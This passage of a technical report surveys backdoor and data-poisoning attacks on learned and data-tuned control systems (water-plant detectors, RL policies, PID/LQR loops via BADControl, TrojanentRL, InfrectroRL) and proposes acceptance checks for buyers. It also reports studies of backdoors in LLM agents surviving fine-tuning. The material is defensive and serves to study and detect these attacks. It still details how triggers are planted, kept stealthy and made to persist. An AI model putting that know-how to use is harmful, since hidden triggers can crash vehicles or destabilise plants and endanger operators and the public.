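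The scores of four simpler detectors never fell by more than 0.07, even at 10 percent. Two of them, principal component analysis (PCA) and a one-class support vector machine (SVM), scored 0.81 on clean data. Random noise in stored readings did little harm to any of them at the one strength tested. None of these tests involved a trigger, so they show how fragile a learned idea of "normal" can be but don't measure how easily someone can plant a backdoor.

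Walita, Erba and colleagues (2023) used a trigger in *Blind Concealment from Reconstruction-based Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*. The attacker they considered was an insider or the firm that trains the detector. Their data set, BATADAL, is based on a medium-sized water network with twelve pumps and valves. Each is on or off, which allows 4,096 combinations, and 4,008 of these never occur in the training data. The attacker wrote one of the unused combinations into 2 to 20 percent of the training rows, and later reported the same combination to hide an attack in progress.

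Across 14 attacks, a clean detector without the trigger caught an average of 58 percent of attack samples, while the backdoored detector with the trigger caught 19 percent. The backdoored detector's average was 52 percent when the attacker could falsify only the pump and valve states on one local controller. The full trigger overwrites all 12 pump and valve states, so it may also hide some attacks from a clean detector, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the drop the backdoor caused.

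The backdoor also left traces. On ordinary test data, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, but the share of attacks detected fell from 60 to about 47 percent. Simply counting the distinct combinations in the log would have revealed the trigger, because the genuine data contained only 88 and the poisoned log contained an 89th.

### Compare with independent copies

None of these studies tested the four checks below on poisoned controller logs, so the claims about what each check would catch are inferences from how the attacks work.

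The reviewer should first compare the data with the copy closest to the sensors, such as the local controller's own memory, an old historian backup or readings from a separate safety system. Spot checks work much better for this data than for rewards because the published attacks alter more rows. If 5 percent of rows are false, 59 rows picked at random have a 95 percent chance of including at least one false row. If 1 percent are false, the reviewer needs 299 rows for the same chance. Compression and interpolation cause small differences even between unaltered copies, so the comparison needs a tolerance at least as wide as the historian's.

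Comparing the copies probably takes a few days if they already exist. Otherwise, the buyer has to start keeping them and wait. The comparison misses anything that happened before the copies separated, including false sensor readings and deliberate bad operation. It also proves little if one administrator controls both copies.

### Check physical balances

CS-GBA's trigger changes one reading but not the related ones, and a heat balance is good at detecting that kind of mismatch. The attack also changes the command but keeps the readings that followed. If the log shows the pump slowing from 60 to 55 percent speed, the flow should drop by about 8 percent, well beyond a flow meter's 2 percent error. A change of one percentage point would be within that error, and CS-GBA keeps its changes small by design.

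A process engineer has to write the balances and explain the false alarms from drifting instruments, and some plants will need extra meters. Staged demonstrations and passive triggers would still pass these checks.

### Look for odd commands with high rewards

Recomputing the rewards removes the false ones that BAFFLE and CS-GBA insert. The next step is to group similar plant states and list commands that differ from what operators usually did in those states but still earned a good reward. High rewards alone are a poor way to identify poisoned records, since a quarter of all records have rewards above the level that BAFFLE uses.

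Counting exact repeats can also help reveal a planted trigger. As published, CS-GBA sets one reading to the same value in 5 percent of records, which would show up as a spike in a histogram of that reading. An attacker could blur the spike with small random changes, and Dai and colleagues' noise tests suggest that some triggers would still work.

Automatic screening tools can be unreliable. Gong and colleagues tried activation clustering, which groups records by the neural network's internal response to them. On the three robots, between 5 and 19 percent of the records it flagged were poisoned on average. Since 10 percent of all records were poisoned, flagging at random would have done about as well. PCA or a one-class SVM is a safer choice for screening the raw readings than the detectors that failed in the SWaT tests, because the screening tool may have to learn from the same contaminated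 log.

Most clusters will have harmless causes. For example, the normal SWaT data begins with about five hours in which the plant fills from an empty tank, according to MathWorks' *Water Treatment Anomaly Detection*. Most of the effort goes into having somebody who knows the plant explain each cluster. The check misses attacks like the one on the racing log, where every command is correct for its state.

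### Train with and without the suspect records

If data from a particular period or supplier still looks doubtful, the buyer can train one policy with it and one without it, then compare their commands. The comparison must include the suspect states, because policies that differ only when a trigger is present will look identical everywhere else. Each version needs several training runs so that the buyer can tell a real difference from ordinary variation. Leaving out each month of a year in turn, with five runs each, takes 60 extra runs.

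A difference between policies trained on different versions of the log doesn't prove tampering. If the log contains only one heat wave, removing it will change how the policy handles hot weather. The comparison can also miss a backdoor if the attacker spread the poisoned rows evenly over the year, because every version of the training set then contains about the same share of them.

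## Checking conventional loops tuned from data

Poisoned logs can also put a backdoor in a controller that has no neural network. PID and LQR controllers, the standard designs in industry, have only a few adjustable numbers, called gains. Software can now calculate these gains directly from logged data, so anyone who can alter the data can influence the gains.

A PID controller for the fictional cooling loop would compare the return temperature with a set point, say 31 °C. If e is the difference, it sets the pump speed to

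u = Kp × e + Ki × (sum of all errors so far × time step) + Kd × (latest change in e ÷ time step)

Kp sets how strongly the controller reacts to the current error, Ki to an error that persists, and Kd to one that is growing or shrinking.

An LQR (linear-quadratic regulator) multiplies each measured deviation by its own gain and adds the results. The engineer chooses how much weight to give deviations relative to control effort, then calculates the gains that minimise the weighted sum of the squares of both.

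### How a log becomes a set of gains

A common way to tune PID controllers from data is Virtual Reference Feedback Tuning, which Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks against Data-Driven Control Methods*, describe and attack. For the cooling loop, the engineer first specifies how quickly the return temperature should follow a change of set point. The software takes the logged temperatures and works backwards to the set points that would have produced them if the loop had already behaved as specified. The differences between the logged temperatures and these imaginary set points are the errors the controller would have seen. The software then picks the gains that best turn those errors into the logged pump speeds, which is a least-squares fit:

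gains = (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹Φᵀu

Here u is the column of logged pump speeds, and the columns of Φ hold the error, its running sum and its rate of change.

Russo and Proutiere proved that an attacker who can change the logged commands by any amount can usually make this fit return any gains the attacker wants. If the changes have to be small, a log with plenty of varied movement limits how far the gains can shift. But in their simulations, logs with more varied movement sometimes made the loop easier to destabilise, so varied data is not a dependable protection.

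Several later attacks are designed to cause instability. *Adversarial Destabilization Attacks to Direct Data-Driven Control* (Sasahara, 2025) does this with small, carefully chosen changes to the log. *Stealthy Sensor Attacks Against Direct Data-Driven Controllers* (Anand, 2025) shows that the attacker doesn't need a model of the plant. *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (Digge, Vanelli and colleagues, 2026) proves the most general result, in which the attacker doesn't need to know the tuning method either.

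The proof uses the eigenvalues of the closed loop, which are the factors by which different patterns of deviation grow or shrink at each step. A loop is stable if they all have magnitude below 1. In the simplest version, the attacker adds δ times the current state to each logged next state. An eigenvalue λ of the real loop then appears as λ + δ in the log. Tuning keeps |λ + δ| below 1, so |λ| must be greater than |δ| − 1. If δ is 2 or more, every controller that looks stable on the altered log is unstable on the real plant.

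A backdoored loop has to remain stable until the trigger arrives, because instability would soon be noticed. An unstable loop could still damage equipment during commissioning.

### Stable but resonant

A stable loop can still amplify some oscillations. If someone adds a steady sine wave to a sensor reading, the plant eventually oscillates at the same frequency. The size of the plant's swing divided by the size of the false one is the gain at that frequency (a different quantity from the controller's gains). The frequency response shows this gain, along with the time lag, for every frequency. The H-infinity norm is the highest gain:

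‖G‖∞ = the maximum over all frequencies ω of σmax(G(ω))

σmax is the gain at ω when there is one input and one output, and the largest gain at ω for any combination of inputs when there are several.

In a standard second-order loop, the damping ratio ζ determines how quickly oscillations die away. For ζ below about 0.7, the peak gain is

1 / (2ζ√(1 − ζ²))

The peak is about 1.2 with ζ = 0.5 and about 5 with ζ = 0.1, although the loop is still stable even at the lower value. In a cooling loop with that little damping, a false swing of 0.5 °C at the resonant frequency would make the real temperature swing by 2.5 °C either side of its set point. The water would then exceed its 32 °C limit in every cycle. The swing takes about five cycles to reach 95 percent of its full size.

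### BADControl

In *BADControl*, Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues (2026) turned this kind of resonance into a backdoor. The attacker alters the tuning data so that the finished loop strongly amplifies one frequency, and later someone outside the system supplies an oscillation at that frequency. The aim is to make the loop overreact until something unsafe happens, so the attack has no fixed target action.

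Let U and Y be the logged commands and measurements, and ΔU and ΔY the attacker's changes. The attacker's problem is to

maximise ‖G‖∞ for the controller tuned on (U + ΔU, Y + ΔY)

subject to three limits:

- No single value changes by more than ε.
- The largest eigenvalue of the closed loop, in size, stays below 1.
- Only a share α of the logged values changes.

The attack software estimates how strongly each logged value affects the peak and selects the most influential ones. It then adjusts them in small steps and retunes the controller after each step. If a step would make the loop unstable, the software stops and keeps the last stable version. The attacker must have a model of the plant and know the tuning method, which is more than the attack by Digge and colleagues requires.

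The next table shows the peak gain of a lane-keeping LQR for different limits, with the study's decibel figures converted to ratios.

| Largest change, as a share of the largest value in the log | No values altered | 10% altered | 50% altered | All altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04% | 1.0 | 1.1 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| 0.1% | 1.0 | 2.5 | 3.9 | 5.0 |

These changes are tiny. If the highest value in the cooling-loop log were 40, a limit of 0.1 percent would allow changes of 0.04 °C, less than the 0.1 °C standard error assumed earlier for the temperature sensors. They would probably also fall within the tolerance for comparing the log with an independent copy. Burbano and colleagues don't report how ordinary sensor noise in the log affects the attack, and noise might force the attacker to make larger changes.

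The lane-keeping LQR has no memory of past readings, but the oscillation can still build up because the vehicle hasn't stopped moving from one swing when the next arrives.

### Crashes and lane departures

The main tests used CARLA, a driving simulator. In the cruise-control tests, the attacker drove at the front, an ordinary car followed, and the backdoored car came third. The attacker sped up and slowed down rhythmically. The ordinary car copied this movement and passed it on to the backdoored car. The backdoored car then ran into the ordinary car, but the attacker wasn't involved in the collision.

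In one example, the cars were travelling at 72 km/h and the trigger frequency was 0.55 radians per second, or one cycle every 11 seconds. The backdoored car was still braking when the attacker began to accelerate, and still accelerating when the attacker next slowed down. It reached 100 km/h and crashed after little more than one cycle.

| Controller | Attacker's maximum acceleration | Crashes with a clean controller | Crashes with the backdoor |
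|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 0.5–3 m/s² | 0% | 33% |
| PID | 3.5–5 m/s² | 0% | 100% |
| LQR | 0.5–3 m/s² | 0% | 78% |
| LQR | 3.5–5 m/s² | 0% | 100% |

The manoeuvre didn't have to be exact. With a maximum acceleration of 5 m/s², random errors of up to 0.6 m/s² made no difference to the number of crashes. With errors of up to 1 m/s², about 60 percent of the crashes still happened.

In the lane-keeping tests, the trigger was a row of patches on the road, spaced so that the car's estimate of the lane centre oscillated as it drove past. The car with the backdoored PID controller crossed the lane line by 62 percent of its own width, or about 1.3 metres, and the car with the backdoored LQR crossed it by 43 percent. The clean cars crossed it by 0 percent because the researchers chose a disturbance that just brought a clean car to the line. The experiment therefore shows how much further the backdoored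 cars went, but it doesn't show that clean cars resist stronger disturbances.

The researchers also tested cruise control on two small robotic vehicles travelling at 1 m/s. When the leading robot varied its speed by up to 0.25 m/s, the backdoored follower crashed in half of the trials. When the variation was up to 0.5 or 0.75 m/s, it crashed every time. The follower with a clean controller never crashed. This is good evidence that the attack works on real hardware, although each attack had only three runs.

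### Which tests did the controllers pass?

The backdoored controllers met the stability condition and drove safely without the trigger. Acero, a tool that searches for driving manoeuvres that cause crashes, found only one crash in 30 runs with the PID controller and none in 30 runs with the LQR.

The Acero result is weak evidence that the backdoor is hard to find. At each step, Acero picks the action that most reduces the time to collision. The trigger requires that time to increase before it falls sharply, so Acero tends to reject the manoeuvres that would activate the backdoor. A search using rhythmic manoeuvres at different frequencies would have had a much better chance of finding the backdoor.

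Burbano and colleagues don't report a step test or a frequency sweep as an acceptance test. In a step test, an engineer suddenly changes the set point and measures how far the plant overshoots. Lowering ζ from 0.5 to 0.1 in the second-order loop raises the overshoot from 16 to 73 percent, which an ordinary step test would expose.

The backdoors in the study varied in strength. The last column below gives the overshoot of a second-order loop with the same peak gain as the backdoored controller. This overshoot is only a rough guide, because the vehicles' loops are more complicated.

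| Controller | Peak gain with backdoor | Peak gain with backdoor and regularisation | Overshoot of an equivalent second-order loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, PID | 1.5 | 1.1 | 29% |
| Cruise control, LQR | 5.2 | 5.2 | 74% |
| Lane keeping, PID | 2.5 | 1.5 | 52% |
| Lane keeping, LQR | 1.9 | 1.0 | 40% |

A commissioning engineer would question an overshoot of 74 percent but might accept one of 29 percent. Yet the cruise-control PID, which had the lowest peak of the four, crashed every time against the harder manoeuvres. A step test can also miss a resonance if the controller smooths set-point changes, as many industrial controllers do, so the engineer should also test the loop with a sudden change in load.

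### Two defences during tuning

Regularisation, the simpler defence, penalises large gains. For a PID controller, the tuning software adds λ(Kp² + Ki² + Kd²) to the error it minimises, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Burbano and colleagues tried values from 0.01 to 100 and reported the lowest peak for each controller. Regularisation reduced three of the four peaks, but not that of the cruise-control LQR.

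It failed there because the LQR's penalty applies to intermediate quantities in the calculation, not to the gains. Even an extremely strong penalty only produces the LQR an engineer would get by fitting a model to the same poisoned log.

For a PID controller, too strong a penalty pushes all three gains towards zero, so the cooling pump would barely respond to a rise in temperature. Burbano and colleagues don't report how much regularisation worsened the controllers' normal performance, so a buyer would have to measure it.

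The other defence, robust optimisation, applies only to the LQR. It searches for gains that perform well on the supplied log while keeping the peak below a chosen limit γ for every set of changes no larger than ε. There are infinitely many such sets, but the matrix S-lemma reduces the requirement to a single condition that standard software can handle. If the attacker's changes are no larger than ε, the peak is guaranteed to stay below γ.

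In the cruise-control example, this defence removed the resonance with little loss of performance, since the frequency response stayed very close to that of the unattacked controller. In general, the extra condition can't improve the performance calculated from the log and may worsen it. The engineer also has to guess ε. If it is too low, the guarantee doesn't cover the attack, and if it is too high, the controller may be sluggish or the calculation may find no solution.

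### The log cannot vouch for itself

Before tuning, an engineer might check whether a simple model of the plant fits the log. *Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design* (Tsuboi, Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that passes this check. The paper's anomaly score measures how far the log departs from the best-fitting linear model. The attack mixes the logged readings in a fixed way, so that a different linear model fits the altered log as well as the first model fit the original.

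On a simulated suspension system, the largest eigenvalue rose from 0.924 to 2.674 while the score stayed at practically zero. Sasahara's earlier method, with changes of similar total size, raised the eigenvalue to 1.234 and produced a score of about 22,000. The test used only 15 noise-free samples and assumed an attacker who knew everything about the plant and the detector. The changes were also visible on a plot, so someone who knew what the readings should look like might have noticed them.

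*Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data* (Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson, 2026) proves that if an attacker can freely alter even one sensor's stored readings, no method can reliably detect the tampering from the log alone, because a genuine log from one plant can be identical to a poisoned log from another. The proof assumes that nobody knows how the sensors relate to the plant's state. Physical knowledge, such as a heat balance, can therefore help, but the engineer also needs some data that the attacker couldn't reach.

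### A frequency sweep at commissioning

The defences above need access to the tuning process. A buyer who receives only the finished gains can still check the loop's frequency response. Nobody has tested the following procedure against BADControl, but it measures the property that the attack has to change.

The reviewer first runs a short experiment on the plant and records it with equipment that the supplier of the original log doesn't control. The reviewer uses this trusted data to fit a plant model and to tune a second controller with the same method and settings as the delivered one. The reviewer then uses the model to calculate the loop's frequency response with each controller, plots both responses on one chart, and looks for a peak that appears only with the delivered controller.

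Controllers tuned from trusted data also differ from one another, so the reviewer should tune several from different stretches of that data to see how much their peaks vary. If the delivered loop's peak is well outside that range, the loop needs retuning whether the cause is an attack or poor data. Retuning means replacing only three gains, which is much easier than replacing a neural network.

The calculation should cover every frequency up to the highest the controller can detect, which is one cycle every two samples. For a controller with several inputs, it should use σmax, since checking one input at a time can miss a harmful combination.

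The engineer then checks the calculation on the plant by adding a small sine wave to the set point or, better, to the sensor reading or the load. The alarms and interlocks stay active. At each frequency, the engineer waits for the old oscillation to die away and then measures the new one.

Suppose the cooling loop's natural period is 20 minutes. To cover periods from about an hour down to seven minutes in steps of 10 percent, the engineer needs 24 frequencies. If the damping ratio is 0.1, a peak of 5 will show up as at least 4.5 with these steps. After each change of frequency, the old oscillation takes about 95 minutes to die away. With two cycles measured per frequency, the sweep takes about two and a half days. Testing only near the peaks in the calculated response would be faster but would rely more on the model.

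Burbano and colleagues' code is public, in an archive also called *BADControl* (2025). A reviewer could use it to build backdoored controllers in simulation and find out how strong a resonance must be for the sweep to detect it.

A small-signal sweep tests the loop only under the conditions in which the engineer runs it. If the controller switches between sets of gains for summer and winter, each set needs its own sweep. Valves that stick and pumps that reach full speed can also make a large oscillation behave differently from a small one.

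### From vehicles to plants and grids

BADControl's experiments involved only vehicles. Burbano and colleagues expect the attack to work on industrial controllers tuned from data, but suggest that in closed environments the trigger would have to come through the internal sensors. In some plants, it may not have to. In the cooling loop, a production planner could vary the heat load every 20 minutes without touching a sensor. Equipment that switches on and off at the same rate could set off the resonance by accident.

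Nobody has shown that the attack works despite the long delays, sticking valves and interacting loops of a real process plant. A slow thermal loop would also give operators some time to intervene, because an oscillation with a 20-minute period takes about 100 minutes to reach nearly full size. The attack is also untested on controllers that damp power swings on a grid, where cycles last seconds and operators would have little time to intervene.

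## Accepting a controller trained by a vendor

A company that buys a finished controller may not receive any of the rewards, simulators or logs needed to review the training. In their work on defences, Vyas and colleagues assume that the user has the trained network, its weights and an untampered environment to run it in, but lacks the resources to retrain it. They say that other papers on backdoored policies make similar assumptions.

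For the fictional pump, the vendor would probably deliver a file of weights and the code that runs them. That code scales the five readings, fills in missing values and converts the network's output into a pump speed. A backdoor in the code could do as much harm as one in the weights. Some vendors also supply a training recipe, which lists the algorithm, its settings and the software libraries. The vendor usually keeps the reward code, simulator, training logs and earlier versions of the policy, either as trade secrets or because the contract didn't require it to deliver them.

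An honest vendor can still deliver a backdoored controller. *UNIDOOR* (2025) and Dai et al. both describe a malicious employee who plants the backdoor and an outsider who alters a shared policy and uploads it again.

### A poisoned library and an edited model

*Beyond Training-time Poisoning* describes two attacks that use different parts of the supply chain. The first, TrojanentRL, is the attack from the reward review that is hidden in a training library's rollout buffer. When a white pixel appears in the corner of the game screen, it changes the stored rewards to favour the target action.

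The attacker only has to get the altered library into the vendor's training software and never has to enter the vendor's systems. Attackers have already used similar routes against ordinary software. The paper cites torchtriton, a malicious package that installation software selected instead of the genuine one. Once the altered buffer is running, it can change observations, actions and rewards, which gives the attacker much the same power as a dishonest training firm.

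The paper says that TrojanentRL survives full retraining, but this holds only if the buyer retrains with the same compromised library. The claim is based on how the attack works, not on a separate retraining test. Training from scratch with a clean library would remove the backdoor. The buffer that plants the backdoor runs only during training, so it may be missing from the delivered package, in which case inspecting the package wouldn't reveal it.

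The second attack, InfrectroRL, edits the weights of a trained model. It needs no training data and takes minutes on a graphics processor. It reserves one neuron in each layer. The first of these neurons takes only the inputs that carry the trigger, and outputs zero unless their values are very close to the trigger values. The later neurons amplify its signal until the target action scores higher than all the others.

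The published trigger sets each chosen input to the top or bottom of its allowed range. In a plant, a temperature sensor could then read at the end of its scale, which a basic range check would flag. A neuron with zero weights on nearly all its inputs is also unusual, so a reviewer could list the first-layer neurons with the fewest non-zero weights. However, an attacker could hide this pattern by giving the other inputs tiny weights.

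The next table gives the results for six Atari games, in percent. "Damage" is the drop in score when the trigger appears, and clean performance is relative to a policy without a backdoor.

| Game | TrojanentRL: success | Damage | Clean performance | InfrectroRL: success | Damage | Clean performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 97 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Breakout | 30 | 41 | 98 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
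| Q\*bert | 31 | 71 | 90 | 100 | 100 | 85 |
| Space Invaders | 23 | 78 | 98 | 100 | 73 | 100 |
| Seaquest | 97 | 99 | 76 | 100 | 98 | 87 |
| Beam Rider | 100 | 92 | 91 | 100 | 76 | 94 |

TrojanentRL did about as well as the paper's rerun of TrojDRL, which also changes rewards. But that rerun succeeded only 27 percent of the time in Breakout, whereas Kiourti and colleagues reported 99 percent or more across their games, so matching it is weak evidence that TrojanentRL is a strong attack.

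The InfrectroRL attack withstood BIRD and SHINE, two published defences that rely on retraining. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, both defences brought the scores of TrojDRL policies back to 20 or more but left those of InfrectroRL policies at about −20. The games tested have discrete actions and image inputs, so the results don't show how well the attack would work on a pump controller with five readings and a continuous output.

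### A second network beside the controller

The main controller's weights can contain no backdoor while a separate trojan network alters its output. *Trojan Attacks on Neural Network Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Younesi, Lucia and Youssef, 2026) describes a trojan of this kind, built for a simulated two-wheeled robot that monitors stock in a shop. The main network turns the robot's position, heading and destination into two wheel speeds. The trojan receives the same inputs and outputs one number, m, which multiplies both speeds.

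The trojan's multiplier, m, is normally close to 1 and has almost no effect. When the robot enters a 20 × 20 cm zone around its charging station, m changes to 0, which stops the robot, or in another version to 10, which speeds it up. The attacker trains the trojan separately and leaves the main weights alone, so comparing those weights with a trusted copy would show no difference.

The trojan isn't perfectly accurate. The published error scores imply that inside the zone, the speed multiplier m averaged about 0.1 in the stopping attack and 9.3 in the speeding attack. Outside the zone, m differed from 1 by an average of about 0.01 in the stopping attack and 0.3 in the speeding attack. The 30 percent average speed error may be harder to notice than it sounds, because m stayed near 1 for most of the route and most of the error probably came from steps near the edge of the zone.

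The robot enters the zone whenever it recharges, so a trial that includes one recharge should expose either version. The attack is more dangerous if it arrives in a software update after the buyer has accepted the controller, a case Younesi and colleagues include in their threat model. They also point out that an explicit rule, such as "stop near the charger", would be easier to find in a code audit than a small trained network.

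### Why fine-tuning may not remove a backdoor

Buyers often fine-tune a delivered policy on their own data or in their own simulator. Results on whether this removes backdoors are less encouraging for control policies than for other kinds of model, such as classifiers, where *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (2022) found that it often did.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, analyse what one step of clean training does to a backdoor. Let L be the backdoor loss, which is low when the trigger reliably produces the target action. If g is the gradient of L, h is the gradient of the clean training loss and η is the learning rate, then

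new L ≈ old L − η × (g · h)

The backdoor weakens only if g · h is negative, meaning that clean training changes the weights in a way that makes the target action less likely. If the clean data never contains the trigger, g · h may be close to zero, in which case training has little effect on the backdoor.

InfrectroRL is an extreme case. Its reserved neurons output zero on clean data, so the gradients for the weights into and out of them should also be zero. Clean training would then leave those weights unchanged, however long the buyer runs it, unless it includes a term that shrinks all weights.

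Gong and colleagues fine-tuned their backdoored policies, which had been trained on logged data, for a tenth of the original training time. They used the genuine records that the poisoned ones had replaced. Before fine-tuning, presenting the trigger every 20 steps cut average performance by 17 to 39 percent, depending on the task. Fine-tuning changed performance under the trigger by only 3.4, 8.1, −0.9 and 1.2 percent on the four tasks.

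*BACKDOORL* (2021) tested policies with memory in two-player games between simulated robots. The trigger was an opponent that stood still. Fine-tuning used 1,000 normal games. The table shows the percentage of games the backdoored robot won.

| Game | No trigger, before fine-tuning | Trigger, before | Trigger, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal, four-legged | 49.9 | 23.8 | 39.0 |
| Run to Goal, two-legged | 47.1 | 9.9 | 5.0 |
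| You Shall Not Pass | 49.9 | 17.0 | 23.8 |
| Sumo | 28.1 | 10.9 | 22.5 |

Fine-tuning recovered more than half of the loss in two games, but the robot did even worse in the two-legged race. More than doubling the training time changed the results by at most about one percentage point. The paper's explanation is that the trigger rarely appears in normal play.

*UNIDOOR* tried to remove backdoors by fine-tuning the policies for a million steps on one pendulum-like task and five million on another. The attacks gradually became less successful but never disappeared. A more aggressive method, which varied the learning rate, weakened the attacks less and harmed normal control. *Manipulating Neural Path Planners via Slight Perturbations* (2024) also reports that fine-tuning had limited success against backdoors in neural networks that plan paths.

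An attacker can make a backdoor more likely to survive fine-tuning by choosing which parts of the network to put it in. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Inject Once Survive Later*, worked with large robot policies that take camera images and written instructions. They found that fine-tuning changed some parts of the network 100 to 1,000 times less than others, and planted the backdoor only in the parts that barely changed. After the user fine-tuned the policy on clean data, the attack succeeded 95 percent of the time in one set of simulated tasks. The rate was 42 percent when they spread the backdoor across the whole network and 11 percent when they put it in the parts that changed most.

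On a real robot arm, the attack designed to survive fine-tuning still succeeded 80 percent of the time afterward, compared with 37 percent for an earlier attack. Even the policy without a backdoor completed only 29 percent of its tasks on that arm, so these figures come from a robot that performed its normal tasks poorly.

*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* found that 5,000 steps of training on clean data lowered attack success in a similar robot policy from 86 to 73 percent. Normal task success also fell, from 95 to 90 percent, so attacks may have failed more often partly because the robot had become less capable overall.

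Language models provide only indirect evidence, because they are much larger than plant controllers and produce text. In software agents, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues found that training on good examples cut the attack's success rate from 100 percent to between 7 and 20 percent, but later reinforcement learning lowered it little further. When the attacker designed the backdoor to survive such training, the attack still succeeded 76 percent of the time in one model after both stages. *Kerkoporta* (2026) found that reinforcement learning restored a coding agent's normal performance while the backdoor worked as well as before.

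The learning rate can strongly affect whether fine-tuning removes a backdoor. In *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026), a backdoor in a reasoning model kept a success rate of at least 99 percent after 25 rounds of fine-tuning at low learning rates. At a higher rate, its success fell to between 0 and 69 percent, depending on how strongly training shrank the weights. Accuracy on clean inputs stayed at 99 percent or more, so a buyer may be able to fine-tune a controller at a higher learning rate than usual without harming it, though *UNIDOOR*'s results suggest that control policies may not tolerate this as well.

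### Inspect everything between readings and command

The published attacks suggest five acceptance steps, although nobody has tested the steps as a complete procedure. The reviewer should first trace every path from the sensor readings to the final command. Each operation on these paths, including scaling, limits and the handling of missing data, needs a documented purpose.

The best check for a parallel trojan, a small network added alongside the main one, is to compare the number of parameters in the delivered package with the documented design. In one robot's controller, the main network has about 100,000 parameters and the trojan adds about 4,600, so the comparison would reveal it. The reviewer can also run the main network alone on recorded sensor readings and compare its commands with those from the complete package, but this exposes the trojan only if the recordings include the trigger.

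An attacker can merge a backdoor into the controller's main weights, as *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* does, which leaves no separate module to find or remove. Some backdoors provably can't be found even with full access to the model, so passing inspection should only qualify a controller for the next acceptance step.

### Rebuild from source

The buyer should rebuild the software using libraries from their original publishers, because the vendor's copies may contain a backdoor like TrojanentRL. If the vendor supplied a full recipe, the buyer can also repeat the training.

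With the same settings, random numbers and hardware, the rebuilt weights may match the delivered ones exactly. A match is strong evidence against attacks that edit the model after training, such as InfrectroRL. It does little to rule out a poisoned simulator or data set, because retraining on the same poisoned inputs would reproduce the backdoor. Small rounding differences often grow during training, and the buyer then has to compare behaviour instead of weights.

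### Compare with a policy trained in-house

The buyer can write its own reward code, train several policies on a trusted simulator or data set, and compare their commands with the vendor's. Any state where the vendor's command falls well outside the range of the in-house commands is worth investigating. The comparison can reveal poisoned training or later edits to the model, but only in the states that the buyer tests.

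The buyer should not build the in-house policy on the vendor's pretrained parts. In *When the World Lies*, Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026) backdoored a world model, a learned simulator that turns observations into an internal state and predicts the result of each action. In one version, the model maps any observation containing the trigger to an internal state the attacker chose, where only the target action appears to lead to good results. That state also occurs in normal training, so the buyer's own training teaches the controller to take the target action there.

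The buyer uses only clean data and never sees the trigger. In the strongest simulated cases, the attack still controlled every step where the trigger was present. Moderate fine-tuning on clean data could leave the backdoor intact, and enough training to remove it seriously damaged normal control.

### Fine-tune across a wide range of states

Training on ordinary plant data does little against a hidden trigger because the data covers too few states. The training should also include rare but possible states, such as a heavy heat load on a cold day, and false sensor readings paired with the command a safe controller would give. Such training is most likely to weaken a passive trigger, because the plant model can produce the triggering state and the reward then penalizes the bad command.

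Dividing each of the pump's five readings into 20 bands gives 3.2 million combinations, which is manageable in a fast simulator. A controller with 80 readings, like the one for the server room, would have about 10¹⁰⁴. Even for the pump, the test could miss a trigger narrower than one band.

When fine-tuning the controller, the buyer should let every layer change and check how far each one moved, since Zhou and colleagues hid their backdoor in the parts that hardly changed. The buyer must also use its own training software, in case the vendor's contains a poisoned buffer. Afterwards, the buyer needs to repeat the controller's performance and safety tests. If the controller still behaves suspiciously, the buyer can try to repair it by retraining, which is a larger job with its own tests.

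### Obtain the training records

The buyer reviews the records last but needs to ask for them in the contract, before training starts. They should cover the rewards, the commands sent to the simulator, the data sources, the library versions and every change to the model after training. The vendor should also record a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint) of the controller file as soon as training ends. If the delivered file has a different hash, someone has changed it since, perhaps for a legitimate reason such as compression.

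As with reward logs, a dishonest vendor can make the records consistent. Signing the model doesn't solve this, since a signature shows who issued a file but not whether the vendor trained the model honestly. Records that the buyer or an independent laboratory collects during training are much better evidence.

### If the vendor refuses

The table gives a suggested response to each refusal.

| Step | Attacks it mainly addresses | If the vendor refuses |
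|---|---|---|
| Inspect the whole package | Parallel trojan, altered scaling code | Don't let the controller run equipment directly |
| Rebuild from source | TrojanentRL, InfrectroRL | Have an independent laboratory do it under a confidentiality agreement |
| Compare with an in-house policy | Poisoned rewards, simulator or data; edits after training | Reject a controller that the buyer can't test freely on chosen readings |
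| Fine-tune widely | Passive triggers, weaker backdoors | Ask the vendor to do it with the buyer's data and a witness present |
| Obtain training records | Poisoned rewards, simulator or data; edits after training | Use the in-house policy for control and the vendor's only for advice |

A vendor may have good commercial reasons to protect its methods, so refusing to disclose them isn't evidence of a backdoor. But it leaves the buyer with less evidence that the controller is safe, so the controller should have less authority. Operators could approve every command at first, as they did for the first six months at the ENEOS plant, but a rare trigger might not occur in that time.

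The buyer should repeat the package inspection for every update, however small, and the other steps whenever the policy or its training software changes.

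## Judging the risk for power-grid controllers

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a triggered backdoor in a learned controller for grid voltage, frequency or demand response. The case for concern rests on work on related systems, mainly forecasting and fault-location models for simulated grids, and cooperating agents in games.

The gap probably exists because few people have looked. In *Data Poisoning*, Agah, Mohammadi and colleagues (2024) reviewed attacks on learned grid tools and found far less work on poisoned training data than on falsified inputs at run time. They attribute this to a common assumption that training is secure. In *Mind the Intention*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) call backdoors "largely unexplored" in power system operation.

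### What the controllers would do

| Job | Typical readings | Commands | Time between commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage control | Voltages, solar output, load | Reactive power, transformer taps, capacitors | Seconds to an hour |
| Frequency control | Frequency, flows to neighbouring areas | Output of generators and batteries | A few seconds |
| Demand response | Load, price, weather, battery charge | Prices, charging rates, thermostat settings | Minutes to a day |

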